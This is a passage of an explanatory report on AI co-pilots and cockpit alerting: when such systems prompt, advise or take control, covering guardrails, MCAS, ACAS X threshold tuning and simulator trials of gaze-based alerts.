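The pilot also flew towards a "geofence", the edge of a forbidden area. Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside it, and the pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it. During this time λ was close to 1, and the aircraft stayed out of the area. In a ten-minute test that combined a geofence, an altitude floor and g limits, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits, but the aircraft crossed neither the geofence nor the floor.

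Sharing control had drawbacks. While the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A sharper takeover would reduce this, but the team chose to leave the pilot more authority. Guardrails also began to act further from the floor than necessary. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the system did not control. An assistant that enforces one limit can let the aircraft approach another that it has not been given.

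These are impressive results against a determined pilot. But the pilot knew about the limits, which were lines in open sky, and had been told to try to break them. The tests are weaker evidence about a startled pilot who feels the controls respond weakly and doesn't know why.

### Air-Guardian steps in earlier

An AI co-pilot that acts only at a safety limit does not respond to earlier signs of trouble. Air-Guardian, which Lianhao Yin and colleagues at MIT presented in 2023, checks for those signs by tracking the pilot's gaze. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* explains the method.

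An eye tracker records the pilot's gaze while a neural network computes its own flight commands from camera images. An algorithm called VisualBackProp produces a "saliency map" showing which parts of the image most affected the network's output. If the pilot's gaze roughly matches the map, the pilot steers. If the two diverge, a "cooperation layer" gives control to the network, even if the aircraft is nowhere near a safety limit.

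The researchers tested the system in simulation and in real flights, in which the pilot and the network used the same images to navigate to a target point. They judged it by path length and a reward score accumulated during the flight. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that it lowered the risk level and reached the target more often. But these measures do not separate useful takeovers from needless ones, so they do not show whether diverging attention is a good reason to take control.

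A mismatch between the pilot's gaze and the network's saliency map may not mean that the pilot needs help. On the fast approach, a pilot might look away from the runway to change a radio frequency or check an engine warning. The map shows what influenced the network's output, which could be the wrong part of the image. Even a match doesn't guarantee safety, since the pilot's gaze and the map could both be centered on the runway while the speed stays too high. A pilot can also look straight at the airspeed without taking it in.

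Divergence is therefore better evidence that something deserves a second look than that the pilot is wrong. FETA, described earlier, also monitors gaze but only plays a prompt, which is easier to ignore than a takeover if the system is mistaken. Air-Guardian's takeovers could also confuse the pilot about who is flying, and feedback on the system included a suggestion to add a display bar showing when it takes control.

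### MCAS and the false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how dangerous automatic action based on a false reading can be. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, not as a last-second rescue system like Auto GCAS, but both systems move the controls without the pilot's approval.

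MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading soon after takeoff. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The original MCAS would have failed the first rule of Auto GCAS because it had no check that switched it off when the two sensors disagreed. It also returned control to the pilot in a dangerous way. When a pilot used the switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later if the false reading was still there. The Lion Air crew corrected it more than 20 times.

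The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that the system used to move the tail surface, but at high speed they could not move the surface enough by hand. An override therefore has to leave the pilot with enough time and control to recover.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It also acts only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilot can counter with the control column. LeClair and colleagues propose that their collision system send commands through an autopilot that keeps to its normal limits, so that a single fault in the collision system can't drive the controls all the way over. They acknowledge that such a fault could still become catastrophic without a proper alert and a timely response from the pilot.

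These protections make a false action less likely, but they also make the system more likely to be off or too weak when the pilot needs it. That trade-off is usually worthwhile for a collision-avoidance system, because pilots rarely need it, while a system that could act wrongly at any time would put every flight at risk.

### Limits that engineers can state precisely

An assistant that acts only at a safety limit works best when it can measure the danger, when the limit holds whatever the pilot intends, and when a known manoeuvre reliably returns the aircraft to safety. Height above a mountain, g-force and the edge of a forbidden area often meet these conditions. Distance from other aircraft can too, if the assistant has good information about their positions. Even these limits need exceptions, because a ground collision system has to allow landings and a pilot may have to enter forbidden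 airspace in an emergency.

The fast approach is a harder case. At 900 feet, the aircraft is heading for a runway and can still go around, so a system designed to prevent collisions with the ground would rightly give no warning. The danger is that the aircraft will run off the far end. An assistant could trigger a go-around when the predicted stopping distance exceeded the runway length. This would work whether the pilot had not noticed the excess speed or was knowingly continuing, a case that the Munich rules handle poorly. But the stopping distance depends on wind, braking and how wet the runway is, and a pilot with smoke in the cabin may reasonably accept a small risk of running off the end.

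Acting only at a safety limit doesn't work when the pilot chooses a poor diversion airport. An assistant can rule out airports that the aircraft lacks the fuel to reach, as the route assistant in the HAIKU project did, but choosing among the rest means weighing the weather forecast, the runway, the nearest hospital for a sick passenger and the crew's familiarity with the airport. The pilot could choose badly and fly for half an hour without crossing any limit. By the time fuel runs low, the better airports may be too far away for any automatic manoeuvre to help.

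The forgotten checklist in Brand and Schulte's helicopter mission is similar. The helicopter was flying normally with its electronic warfare system off, so a supervisor that enforced only flight limits would have given no warning before the enemy fired. To catch mistakes like these in time, the assistant needs information about the task and has to intervene while the aircraft is still well within its limits.

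## Where to set the threshold for a prompt, advice or action

The earlier an assistant intervenes, the less evidence it has that the pilot needs help. An airliner 30 knots too fast at 900 feet may be about to slow down, but one still 30 knots too fast at 500 feet almost certainly needs to go around. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off in car collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary.

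Any threshold is therefore a bet on whether the pilot would have dealt with the problem alone.

### Hits, misses and false alerts

In signal detection theory, an AI co-pilot's decision to intervene or stay silent has four possible outcomes. If the pilot needs help, intervening is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If the pilot doesn't need help, intervening is a false alert and staying silent is correct.

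Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes more misses. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* shows this trade-off in wearable sensors that could warn hospital staff when a patient gets out of bed. With an alarm threshold of 20% estimated probability, the system detected 94.1% of bed exits and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. At 70%, it detected 87.0% and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. To reduce both kinds of error at once, designers need a better detector, such as one that combines the pilot's gaze with flight data.

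About half the flags in the earlier overload detector example were wrong, and that share grows as the problem gets rarer. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, explain that because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms will precede one.

Suppose a pilot needs help in 1 of every 1,000 one-minute windows, and the assistant detects 95% of these and gives a false alert in 2% of the rest. Over 100,000 minutes (about 1,667 hours) of flying, it would give 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, or more than one false alert an hour. Only about 4.5% of its alerts would be correct. Detecting every case would raise that share only to 4.8%, but cutting the false alert rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

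Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. Airliners already carry this system, known as TCAS. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

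### Weighing the costs of being wrong

An assistant that is right 4.5% of the time may still be worth having if its false alerts do little harm and its hits prevent accidents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule for making this comparison. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and could offer to schedule a meeting. The rule is to choose the option with the best expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. With one kind of intervention, this gives a simple threshold:

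threshold = cost of needless help ÷ (cost of needless help + benefit of needed help)

LookOut could also ask the user before acting, so it had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted without asking above the higher one.

The same method works for a cockpit assistant that can stay silent, prompt or act. Let p be the chance that the pilot will not solve the problem alone. The penalties below are invented, on a scale where an unsolved problem has a penalty of 100.

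| Option | Cost if the pilot would have solved it | Cost if the pilot would not have | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Prompt | 1 | 41 | 1 + 40p |
| Action | 20 | 5 | 20 − 15p |

A needed prompt still has a penalty of 41 because the pilot may miss it or respond too late. A needless action has a penalty of 20 because an unnecessary go-around uses fuel, adds work and brings its own risks.

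If p is 10%, the expected loss is 10 for silence, 5 for a prompt and 18.5 for an action, so the assistant should prompt. A prompt has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 1.7% and 34.5%. This range includes the 4.5% in the earlier example, so a prompt can be worthwhile even when about 19 out of 20 are false. Advice would fit between a prompt and an action. If its expected loss were 3 + 30p, it would be the best option when p is between 20% and about 38%.

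### What overload changes

When the pilot is overloaded, a needless prompt does more harm and a needed one is less likely to work. Suppose this raises the expected harm of prompting to 6 + 70p. Prompting is then never the best option, and the assistant should stay silent until p exceeds 17.4%, then act.

The assistant is therefore less likely to prompt an overloaded pilot about a small risk, and more likely to take over when the risk is large. With p at 10%, it would prompt a pilot with spare capacity but leave an overloaded one alone. With p at 25%, it would still prompt the pilot with spare capacity but take over from the overloaded one. Brand and Schulte's helicopter assistant also skipped the prompt when the pilot had no capacity for it, but its rules allowed a takeover only when the risk was high.

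But overload also makes pilots less likely to solve the problem, so p rises. If overload raises p from 10% to 15%, the assistant should switch from a prompt to silence, but if it raises p to 25%, the assistant should act. To choose between these, the assistant has to know both the pilot's workload and how much it reduces the pilot's chance of fixing this particular problem.

Horvitz noticed both effects in office work. Interrupting someone who is deep in another task does more harm, which raises the threshold, while failing to help someone in a hurry also does more harm, which lowers it. A pilot on a difficult approach is often both absorbed and in a hurry.

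The rule's main weakness is that nobody has measured these harms well. If the harm of a needless prompt is 3 instead of 1, the threshold for prompting triples to 5%, and the detector that was right 4.5% of the time should no longer trigger a prompt. The harm of a needless action is even harder to estimate, because it includes what pilots do afterwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites a pilot who thought a single needless fly-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

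### How ACAS X's designers chose their costs

Aviation already has an alerting system, ACAS X, that chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows a large set of hand-written rules, but ACAS X uses a table that a computer has calculated in advance. The computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the best option for each combination of positions and speeds. It assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert. In flight, the system consults the table every second.

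The collision avoidance system's designers chose a penalty for each kind of alert, simulated the results and adjusted the penalties until the system behaved acceptably. They did not measure how bad each kind of alert was. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of this process over 15 months, using more than 100,000 recorded encounters and millions of simulated ones.

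The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it would have switched between climb and descend ten times in 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. They also penalized alerts more heavily the more they differed from what the aircraft was already doing, so the system would choose "level off" over a climb when either was safe.

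In simulation, the final version had a 59% lower collision risk than TCAS and issued at least 50% fewer alerts and 28% fewer disruptive ones. It strengthened its instructions 6% more often because it started with the mildest alert that seemed safe. This is good evidence that starting with a mild alert and strengthening it when necessary can reduce both danger and disruption, at least for a problem that engineers can simulate well.

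Simulations also have to cover the situations in which the system will be used. An earlier version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which Kochenderfer and colleagues had not explicitly included in their model. Adjusting the model's penalties cannot fully make up for a poor estimate of what other aircraft, or the pilot, will do next.

ACAS X is now entering service, and FlightGlobal reports that European rules allow airliners to use the version for large aircraft. An AI co-pilot would be harder to tune the way ACAS X was tuned, because two aircraft's paths show whether they nearly collided, while flight recordings often can't show whether a pilot had forgotten a task or had sensibly put it off.

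### Waiting for better evidence

An assistant can wait a few seconds before deciding whether to intervene, since the pilot may start to correct the problem in that time. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a very early alert can become a false one if the threat disappears, which may make people less likely to respond next time.

Suppose p is 10% on the fast approach, so an immediate prompt has an expected loss of 1 + 40p = 5. If the assistant waits ten seconds, 60% of pilots will visibly start to slow down and need no prompt. For the other 40%, p is now 25% and a prompt has an expected loss of 11, so the average loss from waiting is 4.4. Waiting is slightly better than prompting immediately if the later prompt works almost as well. If the delay raises the prompt's expected loss from 1 + 40p to more than 1 + 46p, the assistant should prompt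 immediately.

Waiting before a prompt has little benefit because a needless prompt carries a penalty of only 1. A false alert that triggers an action carries a penalty of 20, so it is worth waiting longer before acting. This is why Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to pull up.

ACAS X also delays alerts when the evidence is unclear. If two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it can be best to wait until one is clearly going to pass above the other, because an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way.

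Advice is useless once the pilot has no time to follow it. In a simplified version of ACAS X that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the best choice in the last five seconds before a possible collision is to give no advice. The real system allows for a range of delays. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a system designed around one fixed response can be less safe when pilots respond differently.

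An assistant that can act can also take over a task when time runs short. *ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes a planner, developed for NASA, that decides whether the pilot or the automation should handle each hazard. Its designers gave a higher reward for hazards the pilot handled, but assumed the pilot would take longer. In one example with a 20-second deadline, the planner leaves a minor weather problem with the pilot until about five seconds remain, then gives it to the automation. With two hazards, it leaves both with the pilot at first, then gives the one with the lower reward to the automation as the deadline approaches. It makes this switch earlier during landing because its designers assumed the pilot would be slower then.

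Designers set these rewards with sliders on a screen. Carlin and colleagues did not report a test with pilots, but their example shows why a fixed threshold is a poor choice. The same 20% chance of trouble might justify waiting with a minute left, prompting with 20 seconds left and acting with five seconds left.

An assistant that recalculates its estimate every second needs to avoid repeatedly turning help on and off when the estimate hovers around a threshold. One way is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping help.

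### How false alerts and misses change people's responses

The cost table treats each alert separately, but people learn from earlier ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses few dangers. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and people then respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

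This can undo the case for a low threshold. With the original costs, the assistant that was right 4.5% of the time should prompt, because a prompt costs 2.8 and silence costs 4.5. If pilots learn to ignore most prompts, and the cost of a prompt rises to 1 + 80p, or 4.6, silence is slightly better. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods (1985) suggesting that a person with an automated detector may do better than a person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare.

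Misses differ from false alarms because people learn that silence doesn't mean all is well and have to keep checking for themselves. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that experiments have often found false alarms more harmful than misses to performance and trust. But one experiment found that the two damaged trust about equally when both were easy to spot. In another, an AI looking for faults sometimes missed the real one and highlighted an unaffected area, and this did more harm than the two errors' separate effects added together. A cockpit assistant could make the same kind of mistake by prompting about speed when the real problem was the flaps.

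Driving studies also disagree about the size of the cry wolf effect. In an experiment from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, people ignored sound warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. One study found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. These results make it risky to assume that a false alert rate tolerable in cars would also be tolerable in cockpits.

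Pilots often fail to follow alerts, even ones about a possible collision. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There* used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded to TCAS collision-avoidance instructions. It classified 38% of the instructions as followed and 58% as either not followed or met with the opposite response. More pilots were complying 12 seconds after the alert, but almost a third of the instructions were still flown incorrectly.

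False alerts may not be why pilots fail to follow TCAS instructions. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine the reasons. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15% of instructions. The main reason, at 45%, was that they could see the other aircraft. Those pilots may have thought the alert unnecessary even if the system had judged the danger correctly.

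### Alerts that show how likely a problem is

A designer can show the pilot how likely the assistant estimates a problem to be, instead of choosing one threshold. Airliners already grade alerts as warnings, cautions and advisories, but in the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) these grades depend on how urgently the crew must know and respond. The assistant would have to show likelihood separately, because it might estimate only a 20% chance of an urgent problem.

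Suppose the assistant in the base-rate example gives a loud alert when it has strong evidence of a problem and a quiet one when the evidence is weaker. The loud alerts, which have the stricter threshold, catch 70% of the real problems with a false alert rate of 0.1%. The quiet alerts catch another 25%, which brings the totals back to 95% of problems caught and a 2% false alert rate. About 41% of the loud alerts would be right, but only 1.3% of the quiet ones.

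With the invented penalties, the quiet alerts aren't worth giving, because 1.3% is below the 1.7% threshold for a prompt, even though the 4.5% average is above it. At 41%, the loud alerts would even justify an action, although more than half of those actions would be needless. Most pilots would probably object to that, which suggests that 20 is too low a penalty for a needless action.

LookOut signaled its uncertainty by asking instead of acting when its confidence was lower. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week instead of guessing. Similarly, a cockpit assistant that detects a possible configuration problem but can't identify it could say "check configuration" instead of naming the flaps.

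A graded alert is probably easier for a busy pilot to interpret than "41%". But LookOut's users were reading email, so its success would not show that pilots can use graded alerts on a difficult approach. A vague prompt also leaves the pilot more to work out, so an overloaded pilot may benefit from it least.

### Suppressing alerts during takeoff

Designers can also decide in advance to hold back alerts that would be too disruptive at certain times. The FAA recommends suppressing alerts when responding to them or being distracted by them could create a hazard. It also recommends suppressing unnecessary information and combining alerts that share a cause into one. According to an Airbus A320 manual quoted in a forum thread started by Flex (2010), the aircraft holds back some warnings and cautions during takeoff and landing because pilots are busy, and displays "T.O. INHIBIT" or "LDG INHIBIT"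 to let them know.

Alerts can add to a crew's confusion during takeoff. On 13 March 2014, a US Airways crew abandoned a takeoff in an A320 at Philadelphia after receiving a warning message and then a spoken "retard", which normally reminds pilots to pull back the thrust levers when landing. According to Code7700, a site for professional pilots, the aircraft was substantially damaged but all 154 people aboard survived. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, thought the cascading alerts probably played a part. Simulator tests indicated that the aircraft could have kept flying.

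Suppressing alerts also hides real problems. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes crews switching off TCAS instructions in dense traffic to avoid frequent needless alerts, which leaves them without protection where aircraft fly closest together. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports a similar concern that pilots who silence terrain warnings at low altitude can fly into the ground if the weather gets worse.

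An assistant could suppress alerts more selectively by comparing the risk of interrupting now with the risk of waiting. During takeoff, it could delay an alert about a minor fault until the aircraft had climbed safely away, but still report an engine fire. The designer would have to set these exceptions beforehand, since a takeoff leaves the pilot little time to correct the assistant's wrong choice.

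### Setting a threshold from flight data

Airlines could estimate p for some problems from the data their aircraft already record. IATA and EUROCONTROL have published guidance on using such data to measure how pilots respond to TCAS, and a similar method could work for fast approaches:

1. Collect approaches on which the aircraft was too fast at 900 feet, and check which crews had corrected the speed by 500 feet.
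2. Use some of these flights to build a model that estimates p from the speed, thrust, descent rate and other data.
3. Test the model on different flights. When it estimates p at 20%, about 20% of those crews should have failed to correct the speed.
4. Replay these flights with several thresholds, and count the hits, misses, false alerts per hour and seconds each alert would have left the pilot.

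The recordings would include crews who slowed down after a colleague or an existing alert prompted them, so the model would underestimate p for a pilot flying alone without those reminders. Researchers could partly correct for this by removing flights with a recorded alert, but ordinary flight data would not include what the other pilot said.

A replay also can't show how a pilot would have reacted to a new prompt. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign pilots to different thresholds in a simulator, then compare how often they corrected the speed, what else they missed and how quickly they responded after several false alerts. The FAA recommends testing alerts separately and together, with pilots of varied backgrounds and expertise.

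The assistant could then run silently on real flights, recording when it would have intervened. This would reveal false alerts that did not occur in the simulator, without distracting the pilots. Very rare problems would still need simulation, because even a large airline might fly for years without recording one.

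## Whether prompts help or distract pilots

The case for prompting early depends heavily on the assumption that needless prompts do little harm. Hearing "check speed" takes about a second, but much of the harm comes afterwards, when the pilot has to leave a task and then return to it.

### What an interruption costs

Suppose the pilot on the fast approach is halfway through the landing checklist when the prompt comes. The pilot has to notice it, work out what it refers to, leave the checklist, look at the airspeed and reduce thrust. Then the pilot has to remember to return to the checklist and find the right place in it. Pilots miss items at this last step. A pilot who was about to set the flaps may remember thinking about them, assume they are set and go on to the next item.

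Pilots can also fail to switch to the new task. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reviews pilots' tendency to keep trying to finish a task after priorities have changed, and its part in their continuing unstable approaches to landing. A pilot in cognitive lockup could hear and understand the prompt but still carry on with the original task.

Latorella's *Investigating Interruptions* (1999), a NASA report, measured how interruptions affected airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots made about 53% more errors in cockpit procedures when messages from air traffic control interrupted them than when they worked uninterrupted. Pilots need these messages, so even a useful interruption can cause errors in the task it interrupts.

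An assistant that tracks the checklist could wait for the pilot to finish the current item, but probably not the whole list, because the aircraft could lose over 230 feet in 20 seconds on this approach.

### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Pilots can also miss a prompt. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 became absorbed in a burnt-out landing gear light and did not notice that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude. An altitude alert sounded as the aircraft began to descend, but nobody reacted. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people on board.

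In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014) tested whether this happens to other pilots. They had 28 general aviation pilots make two simulated landings, each with an audible alarm. In one landing, the pilots also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. All 28 noticed the alarm in the calm landing, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react properly in the windshear landing. The researchers call this inattentional deafness, which means that the pilot's ears work normally but the pilot doesn't notice the sound.

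Experience with the alarm seemed to help. Of the pilots who had the calm landing first, only three missed the alarm in the windshear. Pilots should therefore probably hear an assistant's prompts in training before they have to rely on them.

These results complicate the plan of prompting first and escalating if the pilot does nothing. A pilot who does not respond to "check speed" may be ignoring it, may be about to act or may not have heard it. A pilot who did not hear it could easily miss a repeat too. A visual or tactile cue may work better, and if time is short the assistant may have to act itself. However, the experiment used an alarm rather than a spoken instruction, so the share of pilots who would miss "check speed" could be quite different.

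### Fifty minutes of alerts on Qantas flight 32

Some emergencies produce far more alerts than a crew can deal with at once. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and fragments damaged many of the aircraft's other systems. The A380 has a central display that lists faults in order of priority and gives a procedure for each. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported that the crew needed about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures.

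They had that time because the aircraft was still controllable and could circle near the airport. They also had five pilots in the cockpit, including two who were there for check flights. They landed in Singapore with nobody on board injured.

Some of the messages called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew left it where it was because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. Each procedure made sense for the fault it was written for, but its designers had not assumed this much damage. An assistant that only read out the procedures would have given the crew one more thing to listen to and might have pressed them to do something they had good reason to avoid.

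It could have been more useful to sort the faults by their effect on the landing, such as weaker brakes or a longer stopping distance, and show the rest only when the crew asked. A pilot flying alone would need this kind of help much more than the Qantas crew did.

### Prompts based on where the pilot looks

FETA, the eye-tracking assistant described earlier, speaks only when the pilot has neglected an instrument. Causse and colleagues summarise its 2020 trial, in which five airline pilots flew landings in an Airbus A320 simulator.

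The prompts drew the pilots' eyes to the speed, vertical speed and heading, but the effect on their flying was less clear. In the easier landings, FETA slightly increased workload and deviations from the target speed, while in the harder ones heading accuracy and situational awareness tended to improve. A likely explanation is that pilots on an easy landing already had the speed under control, so a prompt could only interrupt them. But five pilots are too few to establish that.

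FETA compared the pilot's gaze with a standard pattern, regardless of what the instruments showed. In *Triggering Cockpit Alerts Using an Eye-Tracking-Based Measure of Monitoring Performance*, Schwerd and Schulte (2024) combined gaze with flight data. Their manuscript *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit* appears to describe the same trial in more detail.

Their system stores the value each instrument showed when the pilot last looked at it, and compares that with the current value:

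awareness deviation = 1 − e^(−difference ÷ c)

Here c is a change large enough to matter, set at 30 knots for speed and 200 feet for altitude. The result is 0 when the pilot's last reading is still correct and approaches 1 as that reading gets further out of date. If the result stays above 0.6 for two seconds, a synthetic voice says "speed" or "altitude".

Suppose the pilot last saw 150 knots and the speed has since risen to 180. The deviation is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63, so the pilot gets a prompt. If the pilot then looks at the instrument while the speed stays at 180, the deviation drops to 0 and the system stops prompting, although the aircraft is still 30 knots too fast. The system can therefore alert a pilot who hasn't noticed the speed, but not one who has noticed and is continuing anyway.

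The formula can also produce false alerts. If the pilot last saw 180 knots and the speed has since fallen to the correct 150, the system gives the same prompt. Schwerd and Schulte left out any check on whether the aircraft was off its target because they wanted to observe the system's unfiltered behaviour.

### Faster detection, with a possible cost elsewhere

Ten licensed pilots, half of them professionals, flew two half-hour trials in a generic fast jet simulator, first without the alerts and then with them. They had to hold a speed and an altitude against simulated gusts, follow a route, and respond to messages and warnings. The table shows how long they took on average to look at the relevant display.

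| What changed | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| Speed | 1.25 seconds | 1.09 seconds |
| Route | 1.01 seconds | 1.70 seconds (not a significant difference) |
| Aircraft warning | 3.96 seconds | 1.23 seconds |
| New message | 7.93 seconds | 3.18 seconds |

Pilots usually noticed changes in speed and altitude before an alert was due, so the system could not help with those. It helped by shortening the occasional long lapse. Without alerts, the standard deviation of the time pilots took to notice messages was more than 22 seconds, which means a few went unnoticed for a very long time. With alerts, it was about 3.5 seconds.

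The trial measured flying performance as well as gaze. Speed errors fell significantly. Altitude errors fell and route-following errors rose, but neither change was statistically significant.

Speed errors may have fallen because of practice rather than the alerts, since every pilot had the alerts in the second trial. Practice should also have improved route tracking, so the apparent decline there deserves some attention despite the small sample. Schwerd and Schulte suggest that prompts about speed and altitude distracted pilots from the route, or that pilots stopped listening to the route alerts after too many false ones. They also observed that the alerts increased stress in pilots who were already very busy.

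Most of the pilots said the alerts were helpful and not distracting. But they gave low ratings for trust and for understanding why an alert had come, and some lost trust after getting a few alerts while flying within limits. Nobody had told them how the system worked, so training could remove some of the confusion.

The trial compared the system with no alerts, not with alerts based on gaze alone, so it can't establish Causse and colleagues' claim that flight data substantially reduced unnecessary alerts. Flight data plausibly help, since the system doesn't issue an alert about an instrument whose reading hasn't changed, however long the pilot ignores it. Also checking whether the aircraft is off its target would probably remove many of the remaining false alerts.

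A prompt that shifts a pilot's gaze may not improve the pilot's understanding. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, discusses how little eye tracking can reveal about what a pilot has understood.

### Prompts about the decision to go around

The HARVIS assistant advises pilots to go around when an approach is outside its limits. It prompts them about a neglected instrument only if the reading is also abnormal, a check that Schwerd and Schulte left out.

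Seven professional pilots flew approaches with the assistant in an A320 simulator. According to *HARVIS* (2022), it improved their decisions about going around, and Causse and colleagues add that the decisions were more accurate and better timed. Better decisions are more useful evidence than a change in gaze, because a go-around at the right moment removes the danger. There was no evidence that workload fell. Pilots could leave some of the monitoring to the assistant and focus a little more on the overall situation, but this also raised concerns about complacency.

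The trial suggests that an assistant can justify its interruptions even if it doesn't reduce the pilot's workload. It may have helped that the advice arrived when the pilot already had to decide whether to land. The pilots also said they needed to understand the reason for a go-around alert to trust it. On a busy approach, the alert has to state that reason very briefly, perhaps as "go around, speed".

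Another version of HARVIS helped pilots choose an airport after an engine failure or a medical emergency. In *HARVIS*, Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022) tested it with eight professional pilots, who took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose after the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds after the medical emergency. The researchers considered this quick, but they did not time anyone making the same choice unaided.

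All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven would have used it in operations. But they also said that it showed too much data, which increased their workload, and they had trouble using it all to find the best option. Several wanted fewer airports on the list, and half wanted a more visual display. These are opinions, but they suggest that even a silent display can take a lot of the pilot's attention, which the trial's timings can't measure.

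### The Cognitive Shadow

The Cognitive Shadow goes longer without alerting pilots than most assistants do. It learns how a pilot makes a particular decision and notifies the pilot only when a new decision departs from that pattern. For example, if a pilot who normally goes around when the approach is 30 knots too fast decides to land instead, the mismatch could be a sign of fatigue or distraction.

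Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, tried this with four experienced pilots. The simulator paused at 1,000 feet, and again at 500 feet if the pilot had continued. At each pause, the experimenter asked whether the pilot would land or go around. With data from 63 decisions, seven statistical models ranged in accuracy from 58.7% to 99.8%.

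Causse and colleagues describe a study with three pilots in which models of individual pilots were right about 89% of the time. This is apparently the study that Marois, Lafond and colleagues (2023) published. The figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers had no separate set of decisions for a final test, and they warn that the models may have fitted the quirks of a small sample.

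A model can also predict pilots' decisions accurately without being useful in flight. The 2022 trial paused the simulator to question the pilots, so it did not measure how much a notification would distract someone who was flying. If a pilot regularly continues fast approaches, a model of that pilot's habits would not warn against one. A model built from many experienced pilots could avoid that problem, but it would interrupt anyone whose judgement differed from the group's.

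Some evidence supports having an AI co-pilot speak only when it disagrees with the pilot. Lafond, Labonté and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System*, compared this approach with one that recommended a decision every time. Ramon Alaman and colleagues cite the study as showing the benefits of speaking only when there is a disagreement. The study concerned decisions at sea, where people may have more time to reconsider than a pilot at 500 feet.

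### Speech, text and icons

Designers can also make a prompt less disruptive by choosing its form. Pilots can hear speech wherever they are looking, so it is useful when they have neglected an instrument, but it clashes with radio calls and leaves nothing to look back at. Schwerd and Schulte found that their spoken alerts disrupted the pilots' work, and some pilots wanted sound used only in critical situations.

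Text and icons stay on the display, so the pilot can choose when to look. *ATCion* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both as a supplement to radio instructions. Twelve pilots flew approaches and landings in a virtual Cessna with sound alone, with added text, or with added icons that included some text. The text or icons appeared two seconds after each instruction began and stayed until the next one.

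With sound alone, pilots' accuracy in repeating instructions back to the controller fell from 85.4% for short messages to 48.9% for long ones. With text or icons, accuracy did not drop significantly for long messages. Overall, pilots were significantly more accurate with icons than with sound alone. They missed no messages with icons, two with sound alone and three with text.

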